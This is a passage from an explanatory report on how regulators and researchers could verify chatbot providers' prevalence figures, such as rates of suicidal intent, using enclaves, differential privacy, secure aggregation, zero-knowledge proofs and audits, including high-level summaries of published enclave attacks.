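Google's descriptions of the privacy unit differ. Cheu and colleagues treat each upload as a separate unit, while Tandon's slides from eight months later give "user-level ε=1 for label discovery". There is no sign that anything changed in between. Lagzdin and Ramage had already used the phrase "user-level ε = 1" in October 2025, the same month as Cheu and colleagues' paper, and Tandon cites both documents. Cheu and colleagues list combining several uploads from one user into a single unit as future work, and Tandon does not report that Google has done it.

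The two descriptions agree if each phone sends only one upload per analysis, because protecting the upload then protects the user. Cheu and colleagues write that anyone who wants a unit of one user per week therefore has to schedule the uploads carefully. The policy they describe limits how each upload is used, but not how many uploads a phone sends. An outsider who reads the policy can confirm ε = 1 per upload, but ε = 1 per user per week also depends on the schedule. If Marta's phone sent five notes separately for the same analysis, her limit would be ε = 5.

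Google states that its guarantee for Gboard's word discovery is ε = ln(3), or about 1.1, per device per week, so a suspicion of 10% can rise to 25%. In Google's previous method, each phone added noise before uploading, which gave ε = 10 per device per day against a server that looked at individual reports. One day's report could then turn the same suspicion into near certainty.

Van Overveldt and Ramage report that the enclave version found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days. The old method took weeks and often found nothing in languages with few users.

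### How well it could count a rare behaviour

According to Tandon, Google's production analyses handled batches of up to roughly 100,000 uploads as of June 2026. A batch of that size would contain about 150 cases of a behaviour with a prevalence of 0.15%. Sampling variation would have a standard deviation of 12 cases, compared with 1.4 for the privacy noise at ε = 1, so the 95% range for the estimated prevalence would be about 0.13% to 0.17%. A behaviour with a prevalence of 0.01% would have about ten cases, so it would usually miss a threshold of 19 and go unreported unless its label was on a fixed list.

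The classifier is a bigger problem than the noise, since even a specificity of 99.9% would add about 100 false flags to the 150 true cases. Gemma 3 4B is also small, but larger models are too slow because these analyses run only on ordinary processors. Google wants to use models with more than 20 billion parameters on Nvidia's H100 chips or its own TPUs, but the slides list this as future work.

Lagzdin and Ramage suggest running a second model inside the enclave to grade the summaries that the first model writes for Recorder. A provider could check labels the same way, but this would miss any errors that both models make.

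Enclaves can also make a sample more complete. In Google's earlier method for training keyboard models, phones did part of the computation and had to be available when the server needed them. Only 8.5 million of 35.5 million available devices contributed to a Japanese model over 38 days, and phones available more often were more likely to be chosen. With enclaves, each phone had to upload its data only once. Daly and colleagues collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all. A prevalence estimate would also benefit, but it would still miss everyone who keeps data sharing turned off.

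### Leaks and broken enclaves

Encryption hides the contents of a message but not its size or timing, and an observer can sometimes infer the contents from such details, which are called *side channels*. *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues, 2026) lists six side channels in Google's platform that an insider could use to get around differential privacy. It shows, for example, that the length of an encrypted message could reveal which category a person's data fell into. Google has fixed this by adding a random amount of padding. The paper also proposes a fix for leaks through memory use, but describes the other four side channels as open problems.

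Other researchers have broken the enclaves themselves. TEE.fail, which became public in 2025 (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, *TEE.fail*, 2026), and DDRop, from September 2026 (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, *DDRop*, 2026), require someone to attach a device to the server's memory. BadFuse (*Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, 2026) and the attack in XCA's *Mior* (2026) need only software.

| Attack | Enclaves affected | What the attacker needs | Consequences |
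|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Intel, AMD, Nvidia | Physical access and under $1,000 of equipment | Steals secret keys, forges Intel attestations, and lets unprotected work pass Nvidia's attestation |
| BadFuse | First-generation AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host's software | Extracts the root secret behind the chip's attestation keys |
| Mior | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host's software | Reads and changes protected memory, and forges attestations |
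| DDRop | Intel, AMD | Physical access and a cheap device | Makes protected programs use old data, and forges Intel attestations |

In November, *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that another attack, Skyfall, also exposes data in AMD's enclaves.

Forged attestations are the most damaging result for a system like Google's, because every step relies on attestations being genuine. If the key service accepted a forged report from an unapproved program, it would give that program the keys to people's transcripts. Google's Recorder analysis runs on AMD SEV-SNP, the technology that Mior broke. None of these studies shows that anyone has attacked Google's system, but the attacker they describe controls the server, as Google does here.

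Intel and AMD both treat physical attacks as outside the scope of their enclaves' protection. Chuang and colleagues therefore conclude that users have to trust whoever houses the machine. They also report that Intel can't fix the weakness in its existing chips with an update. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that machines in tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack in this way. Guards can keep thieves out of Google's data centres, for example, but users still have to trust Google because it employs the guards.

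Another weakness of attestation is that it identifies the software but not the machine. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), researchers showed that an attacker could use this to redirect a user's connection from a genuine server to a compromised one without the user noticing. The flaw affected Private Processing, Meta's system for running AI on WhatsApp messages in enclaves. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

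In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, Gascón and Raykova (2026) expect researchers to keep finding new side channels. Google has therefore started combining enclaves with encrypted totals, so that individual data can stay hidden even if an enclave fails.

Even with these weaknesses, an enclave protects users much better than a database of readable transcripts. A curious employee can't browse the transcripts, and a thief with a stolen password gets only encrypted files. A company determined to read the data might still manage it, but it would have to attack its own servers rather than just change an internal rule.

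### The chip maker and fake uploads

Users must also trust the company that made the enclave's chip. AMD or Intel could certify a fake chip as genuine, and a user's phone could not detect the fake. Cheu and colleagues therefore assume that the chip maker is independent of the provider and does not collude with it. That assumption is reasonable for Google and AMD. But if Google moves the language model to its own TPUs, it will have designed part of the hardware meant to keep data from it.

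The enclave cannot verify that uploads are real. Differential privacy still protects a real user even if every other upload is fake, but it does not stop fake uploads from distorting the published rate. If 150 of 100,000 uploads are about suicide, adding 150 fake ones about suicide would nearly double the rate. A provider that wanted a lower rate could halve it by adding 100,000 harmless fakes, or reduce it by leaving out real records about suicide.

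Cheu and colleagues also plan an optional rule that would publish a group only if enough different devices contributed to it. They note that fake uploads could defeat this rule, as planted conversations can in Clio, so it suits only customers who trust the operator.

### When the provider already has the chats

An enclave does not hide conversations from a provider that also keeps readable copies of them, as most chatbot companies do. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, Google's Private AI Compute and Meta's Private Processing are exceptions. They run language models on servers inside enclaves or similar protected environments, so the provider is not supposed to see what users send. Daly and colleagues note that these systems differ in what they guarantee and in how much outsiders can inspect. If a chatbot worked this way and kept no readable history, analysis in an enclave might be the only way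 to measure sensitive behaviours from its conversations.

If a provider stores readable chats, an enclave mainly benefits outside parties. Suppose a regulator doubts a published rate of 0.15%. The regulator and the provider could agree on a program that contains the classifier's prompt, the sampling rule and the formula for the rate, and publish its code. The provider would load the conversations into an enclave, which would output the rate, an attestation and a hash that identifies the exact input file. The regulator could then confirm that the agreed program had calculated the rate from that file, without seeing the chats.

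The regulator could also load its own labelled test conversations, encrypted so that the provider couldn't tune the classifier to them. The enclave would report how many cases the classifier caught and how many non-cases it wrongly flagged. The regulator would still need about 100,000 non-cases to estimate a specificity of 99.9% precisely.

The threat is different here because the provider can already read the chats. It has no reason to break into the enclave to see them, but it might want to forge a flattering result, and attacks that forge attestations would let it do so on its own hardware. A regulator would be safer if an independent company ran the machine, although the provider would then have to send encrypted copies of private conversations to someone else's data centre. Even a perfect enclave can't show that the input file contained all the conversations it should have.

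### Enclave trials for auditing AI

Most proposals so far are for testing AI models. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a system in which a developer and an auditor load a model, the test questions and the test code into an enclave. The enclave produces a signed result for a public registry, and neither party has to reveal its secrets to the other. The researchers built a prototype and ran common benchmarks on Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta.

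MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* suggests that preventing misuse may not require anyone to monitor users' conversations. Enclaves could instead ensure that every use of a model passes through access controls, safety filters and an audit log. This could show a regulator that the filters were running, but to estimate a rate of misuse, someone would still have to count what the filters caught.

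OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for private data analysis, tried an enclave on Nvidia's H100 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute in 2024. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* explains that GPT-2, an open model, stood in for Anthropic's own. The test data came from a public biology dataset, so neither side had a real secret to protect. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the trial fell short of its main goal for this reason.

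In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a test of a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential benchmarks, with OpenMined, the Singapore AI Safety Institute, AVERI and MLCommons as partners. The set-up hides the questions from Google, so the company can't use them to improve later models before a test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has also agreed to study such methods with OpenMined, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*.

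These trials measured how a model answers prepared questions, not what its users talk about. An audit of a prevalence rate could use much the same technology, with users' chats in place of the benchmark. Such an audit is harder because only the provider knows which chats should be in the enclave, whereas an auditor who wrote a benchmark knows which questions should be there.

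## Encrypted totals and zero-knowledge proofs

An enclave keeps data private only as long as nobody breaks the chip's security. Cryptography can provide some of the same guarantees without special hardware. Secure aggregation hides each person's label from the server that adds the labels up, and a zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that it calculated a figure correctly from its chats without revealing them.

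### Masks that cancel

Suppose Marta, Ben and Chloe's phones each label their owner's conversations for the week 1 for suicidal intent or 0 for none. Each pair of phones shares a secret random number below 1,000, called a mask. One phone adds the mask to its label and the other subtracts it. Results outside 0 to 999 wrap around as on a clock, so −742 becomes 258.

| User | Label | Masks | What the server receives |
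|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 1 | + 412 + 87 | 500 |
| Ben | 0 | − 412 + 655 | 243 |
| Chloe | 0 | − 87 − 655 | 258 |

The server adds up the last column and gets 1,001, which wraps around to 1. This total is correct because every mask was added once and subtracted once. The server learns nothing from Marta's 500 alone, since a label of 0 with a different mask could also have produced it. Even if Ben gave the server both of his masks, it would learn only that either Marta or Chloe has a 1.

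If Chloe's phone loses its connection before sending, two masks are left over and the server gets 743. The other phones then have to help the server remove them, so everyone must stay online for several rounds of messages. According to Gascón and Raykova, this has limited the method's use. The number of masks also grows quickly in this simple version, from 3 for three phones to 499,500 for a thousand.

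Because the total is exact, it can still reveal one person's label. Dana's manager would see a one and then a zero, just as before. Cheu and colleagues describe systems in which each device adds a little noise, so that the total has as much as differential privacy requires. If the total noise across a million phones needs a standard deviation of 1.4, compared with an error of 960 for randomized response at the same ε, each phone's noise needs a standard deviation of only 0.0014, and nearly all of them would add zero. However, a dishonest server could surround Marta's phone with fake ones that add no noise, and her phone's small share would not hide her label.

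### Splitting a report between servers

Prio, which Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh published in 2017, relies on two or more servers instead of masks between phones. The servers are run by organisations that do not share what they receive. Marta's phone splits her 1 into two random-looking numbers, such as 417 and 584, and sends one to each server. Each server adds up the numbers it receives from all users and publishes only the sum. The two sums together give the count. A provider could run one server and a regulator the other, but if they colluded, they could read every label.

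Since neither server sees a whole label, a modified app could split the number 5 instead of a 1 and count as five people. Prio therefore makes the phone attach a proof that its label x is 0 or 1, which is true exactly when x(x − 1) = 0. In a simplified version, the phone picks two random numbers, u and v, and forms two straight lines and their product:

f(t) = u + (x − u)t

g(t) = v + (x − 1 − v)t

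h(t) = f(t) × g(t)

At t = 1, the lines reach x and x − 1, so h(1) is x(x − 1) and should be zero. The phone splits u, v and the coefficients of h between the servers in the same way as the label. The servers combine their shares of h(1) and reject the report if the result is not zero. They then choose a random point, reveal the values of f, g and h there, and check that the value of h is the product of the other two. These values don't reveal x, because u and v are random.

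Suppose the phone tries to submit x = 5, with u = 3 and v = 5. The lines are 3 + 2t and 5 − t, and their true product is 20 at t = 1. To pass the first test, the phone has to send a false curve that equals zero at t = 1, such as 15 + 7t − 22t². If the servers then pick t = 7, the lines multiply to −34 but the false curve gives −1,014, so the servers reject the report without learning that it contained a 5. A false curve can match the true product at two points at most, and real systems pick t from so many points that a cheat has almost no chance of passing.

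This check stops a phone from being counted five times, but the phone can still send a 1 when its real label is 0. Companies that already store the chats could use Prio or secure aggregation to produce an industry-wide total without revealing their own counts to each other.

### Google's system for Android

The system that Gascón and Raykova presented in May 2026 needs only one message from each phone. It encrypts the labels so that both the encrypted values and the keys can be added up. In a toy version, Marta hides her 1 by adding a key of 300, Ben hides his 0 with 450 and Chloe hides hers with 120. The encrypted values (301, 450 and 120) add up to 871 and the keys to 870. Subtracting one from the other gives the total, 1, so the server needs only the combined key. Members of small committees of phones each hold only a piece of the information that unlocks the total, with noise already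 added.

The server does this inside an enclave, where an intruder should find only encrypted labels. The design resembles Willow, a 2024 protocol whose lead author, James Bell-Clark, also contributed to Google's system. *DisAgg* (2026) notes that Willow's committee members must complete two rounds of set-up and two of decryption, and that a separate committee handles verification. In *OPA* (2024), a rival design, committee members communicate only once per total, and the server can reject invalid inputs.

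Google developed its system with the team behind SafetyCore, an Android service that supports on-device detection of unwanted content. Engineers want to know how often the detectors are right, including their "true positive" rate, without seeing the content. Encryption can protect such a count, but it cannot establish whether an alert was correct. A phone could report that its user dismissed a warning, but people also dismiss correct warnings. It could not report content that its detector had missed, which is needed to estimate the true positive rate.

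By May 2026, Google had deployed the enclave analysis for Recorder and two earlier generations of secure aggregation, which needed several rounds of messages. It is less clear whether the new system is in use, because the announcement describes Google as already using it with SafetyCore but also says that SafetyCore "will leverage" it. The announcement gives no results, value of ε or number of phones.

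### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

When a provider calculates a rate from chats it already holds, outsiders need some assurance that the published figure came from those chats. A *commitment* is a short code that fixes a value without revealing it. The provider publishes the code and can later open the commitment by publishing the value and the secret random number used to make the code.

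Biswas and Cormode (2022), in *Verifiable Differential Privacy*, use a type called a Pedersen commitment. With tiny numbers, a commitment to the value x with the random number r could be

C(x, r) = the remainder when 2^x × 3^r is divided by 23

Marta's label of 1 with r = 2 gives the code 18. A label of 0 with r = 9 also gives 18, so nobody can tell from the code alone which label was used. With numbers this small, the provider could find the second combination and later claim that the label was 0. Real systems use numbers so large that no known method could find a second combination in a reasonable time.

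These commitments can also be added up without opening them. Ben's label of 0 with r = 5 gives 13. Multiplying the two codes gives 18 × 13 = 234, which leaves a remainder of 4. This is the commitment to a total of 1 with r = 2 + 5 = 7, so the provider can open the total without revealing either label.

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a checker that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. The prover usually has to answer a random challenge that it would almost certainly fail if the statement were false, as in Prio's test at a random point. Biswas and Cormode use such a proof to show that a commitment contains either 0 or 1 without revealing which.

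### From private logs to a proven rate

A provider could combine these tools to prove the share of conversations with suicidal intent:

1. It commits to the week's logs. One short code can cover a billion conversations, and changing any of them afterwards would change the code. Whether the logs were complete to begin with is a separate question.
2. It commits to the classifier, including the model's weights, and publishes the instructions.
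3. If it labels only a sample, it and the outside party choose the conversations together, at random, after the first two steps. Otherwise the provider could look for a sample with a low rate.
4. For each chosen conversation, it commits to a label and proves that the committed classifier gives that label for the committed text.
5. Anyone can multiply the commitments to the labels. The provider opens the result, which reveals the total.

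Counting users takes more work, because the provider also has to prove which labels belong to the same account and count each account only once. Either way, the proof covers only the calculation, not whether the labels are right.

### Noise as an alibi

The provider has to add noise to the total to make the result differentially private, but it can then use the noise to explain away a wrong figure. Suppose it publishes weekly counts with the noise of 73.5 users from the earlier example, but draws that noise 40 times and keeps the lowest draw. A true count of 1,500 would typically come out about 175 too low, and the provider could blame the difference on privacy. It can't reveal the noise to clear itself, because anyone could then subtract it and recover the exact count.

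Biswas and Cormode address this problem. The provider first commits to a long list of secret bits and proves that each is 0 or 1. It then flips a public coin with the outside party for each bit. For each flip, both sides commit to a random number and then reveal it, and the sum determines the result. The coin is fair as long as one side is honest. If either side refuses to reveal its number, the process stops, so the provider can't secretly try again.

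Each secret bit flips if its coin shows 1, and anyone can make this change to the commitment without knowing the bit. The number of ones in the altered list is the noise. The provider adds it to the count and opens only the combined total. The provider couldn't choose the noise because it had committed to its bits before the coins were tossed, and the outside party can't subtract the noise because it never learns the bits.

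For n bits, Biswas and Cormode give a limit on privacy loss of

ε = 10 × √(ln(2/δ)/n)

With δ = 10⁻⁸, an ε of 1 takes about 1,900 bits. The noise then has a standard deviation of 22 users, compared with 1.4 for the Laplace mechanism. For a count of 1,500 from a million users, it would raise the total error, including sampling error, from 39 to about 44, a small increase in exchange for noise that the provider can't choose. The formula also seems to overestimate the noise needed, since noise of about this size gave an ε of only 0.3 in the example with shuffled reports.

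Biswas and Cormode also show how to combine their method with Prio, so that the servers must prove they added their noise honestly. *Verifiable Exponential Mechanism for Median Estimation* (2025) extends the idea from counts to medians, and cites other work on stopping people from manipulating randomized response. All these guarantees assume some limit on computing power. Biswas and Cormode prove that no protocol can protect both the users' data from a checker with unlimited computing power and the result from a provider with unlimited computing power.

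### What a million proven labels would cost

Proving what the classifier did is the slowest step, because a language model performs billions of calculations for every token (a word or part of a word). *DiFR* (2025) reports that, as of November 2025, one system needed 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, and another needed 803 seconds for a single run of a 13-billion-parameter model. At the first system's speed, proving one token for each of a million conversations would have taken 84 years.

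A year later, such proofs are much faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype for proving that a particular model produced a reply. The tests used Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active per token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports a speed of about 110 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100 chip. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, the only previous proof for this model took 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens.

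The other recent system is Sable (Solberg, 2026), from the company MoonMath.ai. It proved a run of the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, for 6.4 cents. Proving four such inputs in one proof reduced the cost to 4.4 cents each.

FlashProve suits labelling in one respect, because by default it proves only the single token that follows a text of 1,024 tokens, and a yes-or-no label can be a single token. The table scales the published figures to a million conversations, assuming that an H100 costs $3 an hour. The text length has to include the classifier's instructions as well as the conversation.

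| System and length of each input | Time on one GPU | Cost | Size of the proofs | Time to check on one processor core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve, 1,024 tokens | 108 days | $7,800 | 19 TB | 243 days |
| Sable, 4,096 tokens, four per proof | 2 years | $44,000 | 63 TB | 78 days |
| Sable, 16,384 tokens | 13 years | $280,000 | 360 TB | 465 days |

A large provider would have the resources for any of these. With 100 chips, the workload in the first row would take about a day. Generating the proofs still takes far more computation than generating the labels. Pogorelec puts FlashProve's overhead at 72 to 94 times the normal computing time, and Solberg reports 41 to 50 times for Sable with this model.

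Neither system would work unchanged, because the checker must not see the conversations. FlashProve hides the model's weights, but it was designed for clients who already know what they asked. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and a proof that covers several inputs reveals them to everyone who checks it. FlashProve is also new, and although Anthropic's team wrote machine-checked proofs of the protocol, it doesn't guarantee that these proofs, the technical paper and the program all describe exactly the same system.

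The classifier would change slightly too. Ordinary language models use rounded decimal arithmetic, and the same input can give different results depending on what else the chip is processing. Both systems therefore replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Solberg found that Sable's version of Qwen2.5 chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time on Wikipedia text. Labels for clear cases should agree much more often, but if the conversion made a classifier with 99.9% specificity wrongly flag one more non-case in a thousand, its false flags would double. The provider would need to measure the error rates of the whole-number version and use that version for the published rate.

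### Proving a random subset

A provider doesn't have to prove every label. It could label all million conversations, commit to the labels and then flip coins with the outside party to decide which ones to prove. If a share f of the labels is false and the provider has to prove k of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^k

Suppose the provider halves the apparent rate by changing 750 of 1,500 positive labels to negative. Only 0.075% of the million labels are then false, but about 4,000 proofs would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. FlashProve could produce them in about ten hours on one chip, for around $30. A single failed proof would expose the provider, because an honest provider using whole-number arithmetic would never have one. If the provider changed only 75 labels, lowering the rate by 5%, it would take about 40,000 proofs to have the same chance of catching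 at least one.

Other designs check only part of the computation behind each answer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which the provider commits to all the intermediate values and then reveals those along a path through the model. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof with an older system. But the checker sees some of the model's weights and intermediate values, and the intermediate values could reveal something about a private conversation.

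*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) combines sampling with zero-knowledge proofs and lets the provider run its model with ordinary arithmetic. The default setting checks 315 random pieces of the computation and the generated text. It reliably catches a provider that did at least half of the work wrongly, for example by switching to a cheaper model. Lowering that threshold to a tenth of the work requires checking 2,073 pieces and about 6.6 times as much computing.

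Falsifying a label takes a much smaller change. If the classifier writes twenty tokens of reasoning and ends with "yes", replacing the last word alters only about 5% of the text. Song explicitly excludes such small changes from the guarantee. A single-token answer would not solve the problem, because the provider could still tamper with a small part of the computation that produces it. Proving a few thousand labels completely is therefore a safer way to check a rate than proving part of the work behind all one million.

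## What outsiders can check without reading the chats

A provider can show that it ran its classifier honestly on the logs it committed to by proving a few thousand of its labels. A claim such as "0.15% of weekly users" also depends on complete logs, a random sample, a sensible definition and a classifier with known errors. The provider must compute the sum and add the noise correctly, and publish the result even if it is unflattering. No single method can assure outsiders of all this.

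### Six links in one figure

| What has to be true | What can establish it | What can't |
|---|---|---|
| The logs are complete | Receipts that users check, test conversations, an auditor inside the company | A proof or an enclave, since both start from whatever file the provider supplies |
| The sample is random | A draw that the provider and the outside party make together, after the provider commits to its logs | The provider's description of its own procedure |
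| The definition is sound | Reading the classifier's published instructions | Attestation of a program whose prompt is secret |
| The classifier has the stated errors | Human labels on a random sample of real traffic, and test conversations for sensitivity | Tests on public chats, or agreement between two models |
| The sum and the noise are right | A zero-knowledge proof, or an enclave that nobody has broken | The published figure on its own |
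| The provider isn't hiding worse results | A publication schedule fixed in advance, a contract, sworn testimony | Any check on a figure that the provider has chosen to publish |

Publishing the definition of the behaviour is the easiest fix. OpenAI published the full labelling instructions for Signals. Its October 2025 post on mental health mentions detailed guides, called "taxonomies", that define what counts as a sign of crisis, but doesn't include them. A provider has some reason to keep its instructions for detecting misuse secret, because people could use them to avoid detection, but that reason is much weaker for suicidal intent.

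The last link is easy to overlook because a provider can mislead with figures that are all true. Suppose the weekly rate averages 0.15% and varies from week to week with a standard deviation of 0.015 percentage points. The lowest of 52 weeks will typically be about 0.12%. A provider could publish only that week's rate, with a valid proof. Medical researchers guard against selective reporting by registering trials before they start, and a provider could likewise announce in advance which weeks it will measure and what definition it will use. OpenAI warned in October 2025 that future measurements might not be comparable with its first ones. The warning is fair for a new method, but it doesn't commit the company to a second measurement.

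### A perfect proof about incomplete logs

Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations in a week, of which 1,500 (0.15%) involve suicidal intent. A tenth of all conversations, including 600 of the 1,500, take place in a temporary mode that leaves no record. The stored logs then hold 900,000 conversations and 900 cases. If the provider commits to these logs, labels them with a faultless classifier and proves every step, everyone who checks the proof will conclude that the rate is exactly 0.10%, a third below the true rate, because the proof covers only stored conversations.

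Nobody in this example has lied, but the proof covers only the file, which leaves out the people who most wanted privacy. A dishonest provider could get the same result by dropping the 600 conversations before committing to the file.

According to the News Plaintiffs (2026), a group of publishers suing OpenAI over copyright, the company deleted billions of ChatGPT conversations that users had removed or had held with history switched off. The public version of their court filing redacts the share of all conversations that this represents, so the size of the gap isn't public. The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI destroyed nearly all logs from its API, the service through which other companies build products on its models. A companion app built this way would not appear in a count of ChatGPT users.

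The News Plaintiffs quote OpenAI as telling the court that it keeps chats for 30 days even when they are marked for deletion. A provider that does this could commit to the week's logs before the deletions take effect, if its promises to users allowed that.

Users could help check that the logs are complete if the provider built its commitment as a *hash tree*. Software turns each conversation into a short code, combines the codes in pairs, and keeps combining the results in pairs until one code is left, which the provider publishes. To show a user that their conversation is included, the provider sends them the other codes needed to recompute the published code from their own, about 30 for a billion conversations. If the result matches the published code, their conversation is in the logs.

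If 3,000 randomly chosen users each checked whether one of their conversations had been included, and all of them had, at most about 0.1% of conversations could be missing. If the behaviour's prevalence is 0.15%, that missing 0.1% could contain two-thirds of the cases. The check works much better on conversations that contain the behaviour. If 300 of these were checked and all had been included, at most about 1% of the cases would be missing. Few people in crisis would volunteer for this, so most of the 300 would probably have to be test conversations.

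Receipts can't reveal fake conversations that a provider adds to dilute the rate. But to halve the rate this way, the provider would have to double the number of users, which would be hard to reconcile with the audience figures it gives investors and advertisers.

### Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers

In Anthropic's 2026 pilot, three outside groups investigated their own questions about private Claude conversations: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic believes this was the first time outsiders had run public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data.

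The partnerships began in February. Each group wrote a set of facets and tried them on WildChat. Anthropic then ran the final versions on samples from April and May, using about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations each for Stanford and Oxford and about 250,000 from the coding tool Claude Code for METR. All the conversations came from users on Free, Pro and Max plans. The Claude Code sample included only people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

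The collaboration agreements limited Anthropic's right of review to user privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and research accuracy. Within those limits, it asked the groups to correct some of their descriptions of its system. The groups are free to publish findings that embarrass the company.

Anthropic's staff read every cluster before releasing it and redacted or removed a few:

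| Group | Clusters redacted or removed | Share of conversations in them |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The Oxford row leaves out the badly worded facet that Anthropic withdrew entirely. Anthropic says the clusters it withheld for safety described how users got around its safeguards. It shared most of the clusters about the misuse itself, and says it told the researchers the reason for each change.

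These shares are small for a study of how people work with AI, but they would be large for a study of a rare behaviour. Withholding 4.28% of 250,000 conversations removes 10,700, while a behaviour with a prevalence of 0.15% would appear in only 375. The researchers cannot confirm what the withheld clusters contained. Nothing suggests that Anthropic hid such a behaviour, and its stated reasons for withholding the clusters are sensible, but readers have to take them on trust.

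The questions and conclusions were therefore independent, but the measurement was not. Anthropic drew the samples, ran the analysis on its own servers with its own model, paid for it and decided which outputs to release. It also chose the partners, partly because it already had relationships with them. Of the six links, the pilot opened the definition to outsiders, and the contract made it somewhat harder for the company to withhold unfavourable results. Outsiders still had to take Anthropic's word for the completeness of the logs, the randomness of the sample and the arithmetic, and nobody knew the error rates on real conversations.

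METR partly got around that last problem. Its study relied on Claude's estimates of how long coding tasks would have taken without AI, so METR compared such estimates with known completion times from an earlier study of developers and found that they were correlated. A researcher studying suicidal intent in private conversations couldn't run the same check, because there is no comparable set of cases with known answers.

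With little extra work, Anthropic could reduce what outsiders still have to take on trust. It could commit to a fixed set of eligible conversations before sampling, then let the researchers supply the random numbers that pick the sample. It could also rerun part of each study on a second sample. However, Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive even without these steps, and is still working out whether it can offer the programme to more researchers.

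### Auditors inside the company

Meta has for years published prevalence figures for Facebook and Instagram, which estimate the share of all views that were of rule-breaking content. An accounting firm has examined these figures. According to Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), staff draw a sample of views, at least two people label each item, and a third settles disagreements. The sampled parts of the two services account for more than 90% of views.

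Meta has reported more human review for its estimates than any chatbot company has for its crisis rates. Even so, for the last quarter of 2021 it gave only an upper limit for suicide and self-injury content, "at most 0.05%" of views on each service, as it does for other categories with very few violations. OpenAI gives no upper limits or ranges with its figures.

Sarang (2020) announced Meta's plan for an audit in *Independent Audit of Community Standards Enforcement Report Metrics* in August 2020. Meta chose EY (Ernst & Young) as the auditor in May 2021 and published EY's findings a year later. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results*, EY had full access to the necessary data and to dozens of employees. EY concluded that the controls were suitably designed and that Meta had calculated its figures fairly for the one quarter audited.

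EY's opinion explicitly excludes whether Meta had identified and labelled violating content correctly. It therefore supports the calculation and, to some extent, the handling of the data behind it, but not the definition or the labels. Meta's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019) describes an earlier review of the method by an advisory panel of academics and other experts, who were asked to assess whether the metrics were meaningful.

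An auditor who checks only the arithmetic behind a prevalence estimate would miss the effect of changes in labelling. In late 2025, the estimated prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%, an increase of about half. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that prevalence only "appeared to increase", because the company had improved its reviewers' training and changed how they worked.

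Meta announced in the same document that it was starting to use AI to measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. In the next one, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21% over two quarters. Meta attributes the rise to real-world events. It may well be right, but an outsider can't separate the effect of those events from the effect of a new way of measuring. EY's 2022 opinion describes a process that Meta has since begun to change.

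A chatbot company could hire an auditor on the same terms. The auditor could check completeness by tracing conversations from the live service into the logs and asking engineers what the pipeline drops. The result would mean little unless the contract also covered the labels, which would require letting clinicians read some chats.

### Access under European law

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. ChatGPT is the first generative AI service in that category, according to Out-Law News' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so nobody has yet used the powers created by the designation to check a figure about ChatGPT.

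*What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that OpenAI will have to assess the "systemic risks" of its service, including harm to mental well-being, and submit to independent audits. Vetted researchers will be able to request data to study those risks. Other researchers, including those at nonprofits, will get access only to data that is publicly visible on the service, which includes almost nothing from private chats.

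The designation is based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function, but someone who talks to ChatGPT about wanting to die may never trigger a search. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" that the risk assessment must cover, but they consider the question open. If the Commission or a court decides that the chat function is not covered, outsiders' strongest access right would not extend to most of the conversations that matter here.

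On the broad view, researchers could settle many questions without first asking for chats. They could examine the classifier's instructions, its test results, the list of exclusions and the unpublished weekly figures, none of which contains a user's words. Asking for the unpublished figures would also be one of the few ways to test whether the provider has withheld anything.

### Chat logs in the New York Times case

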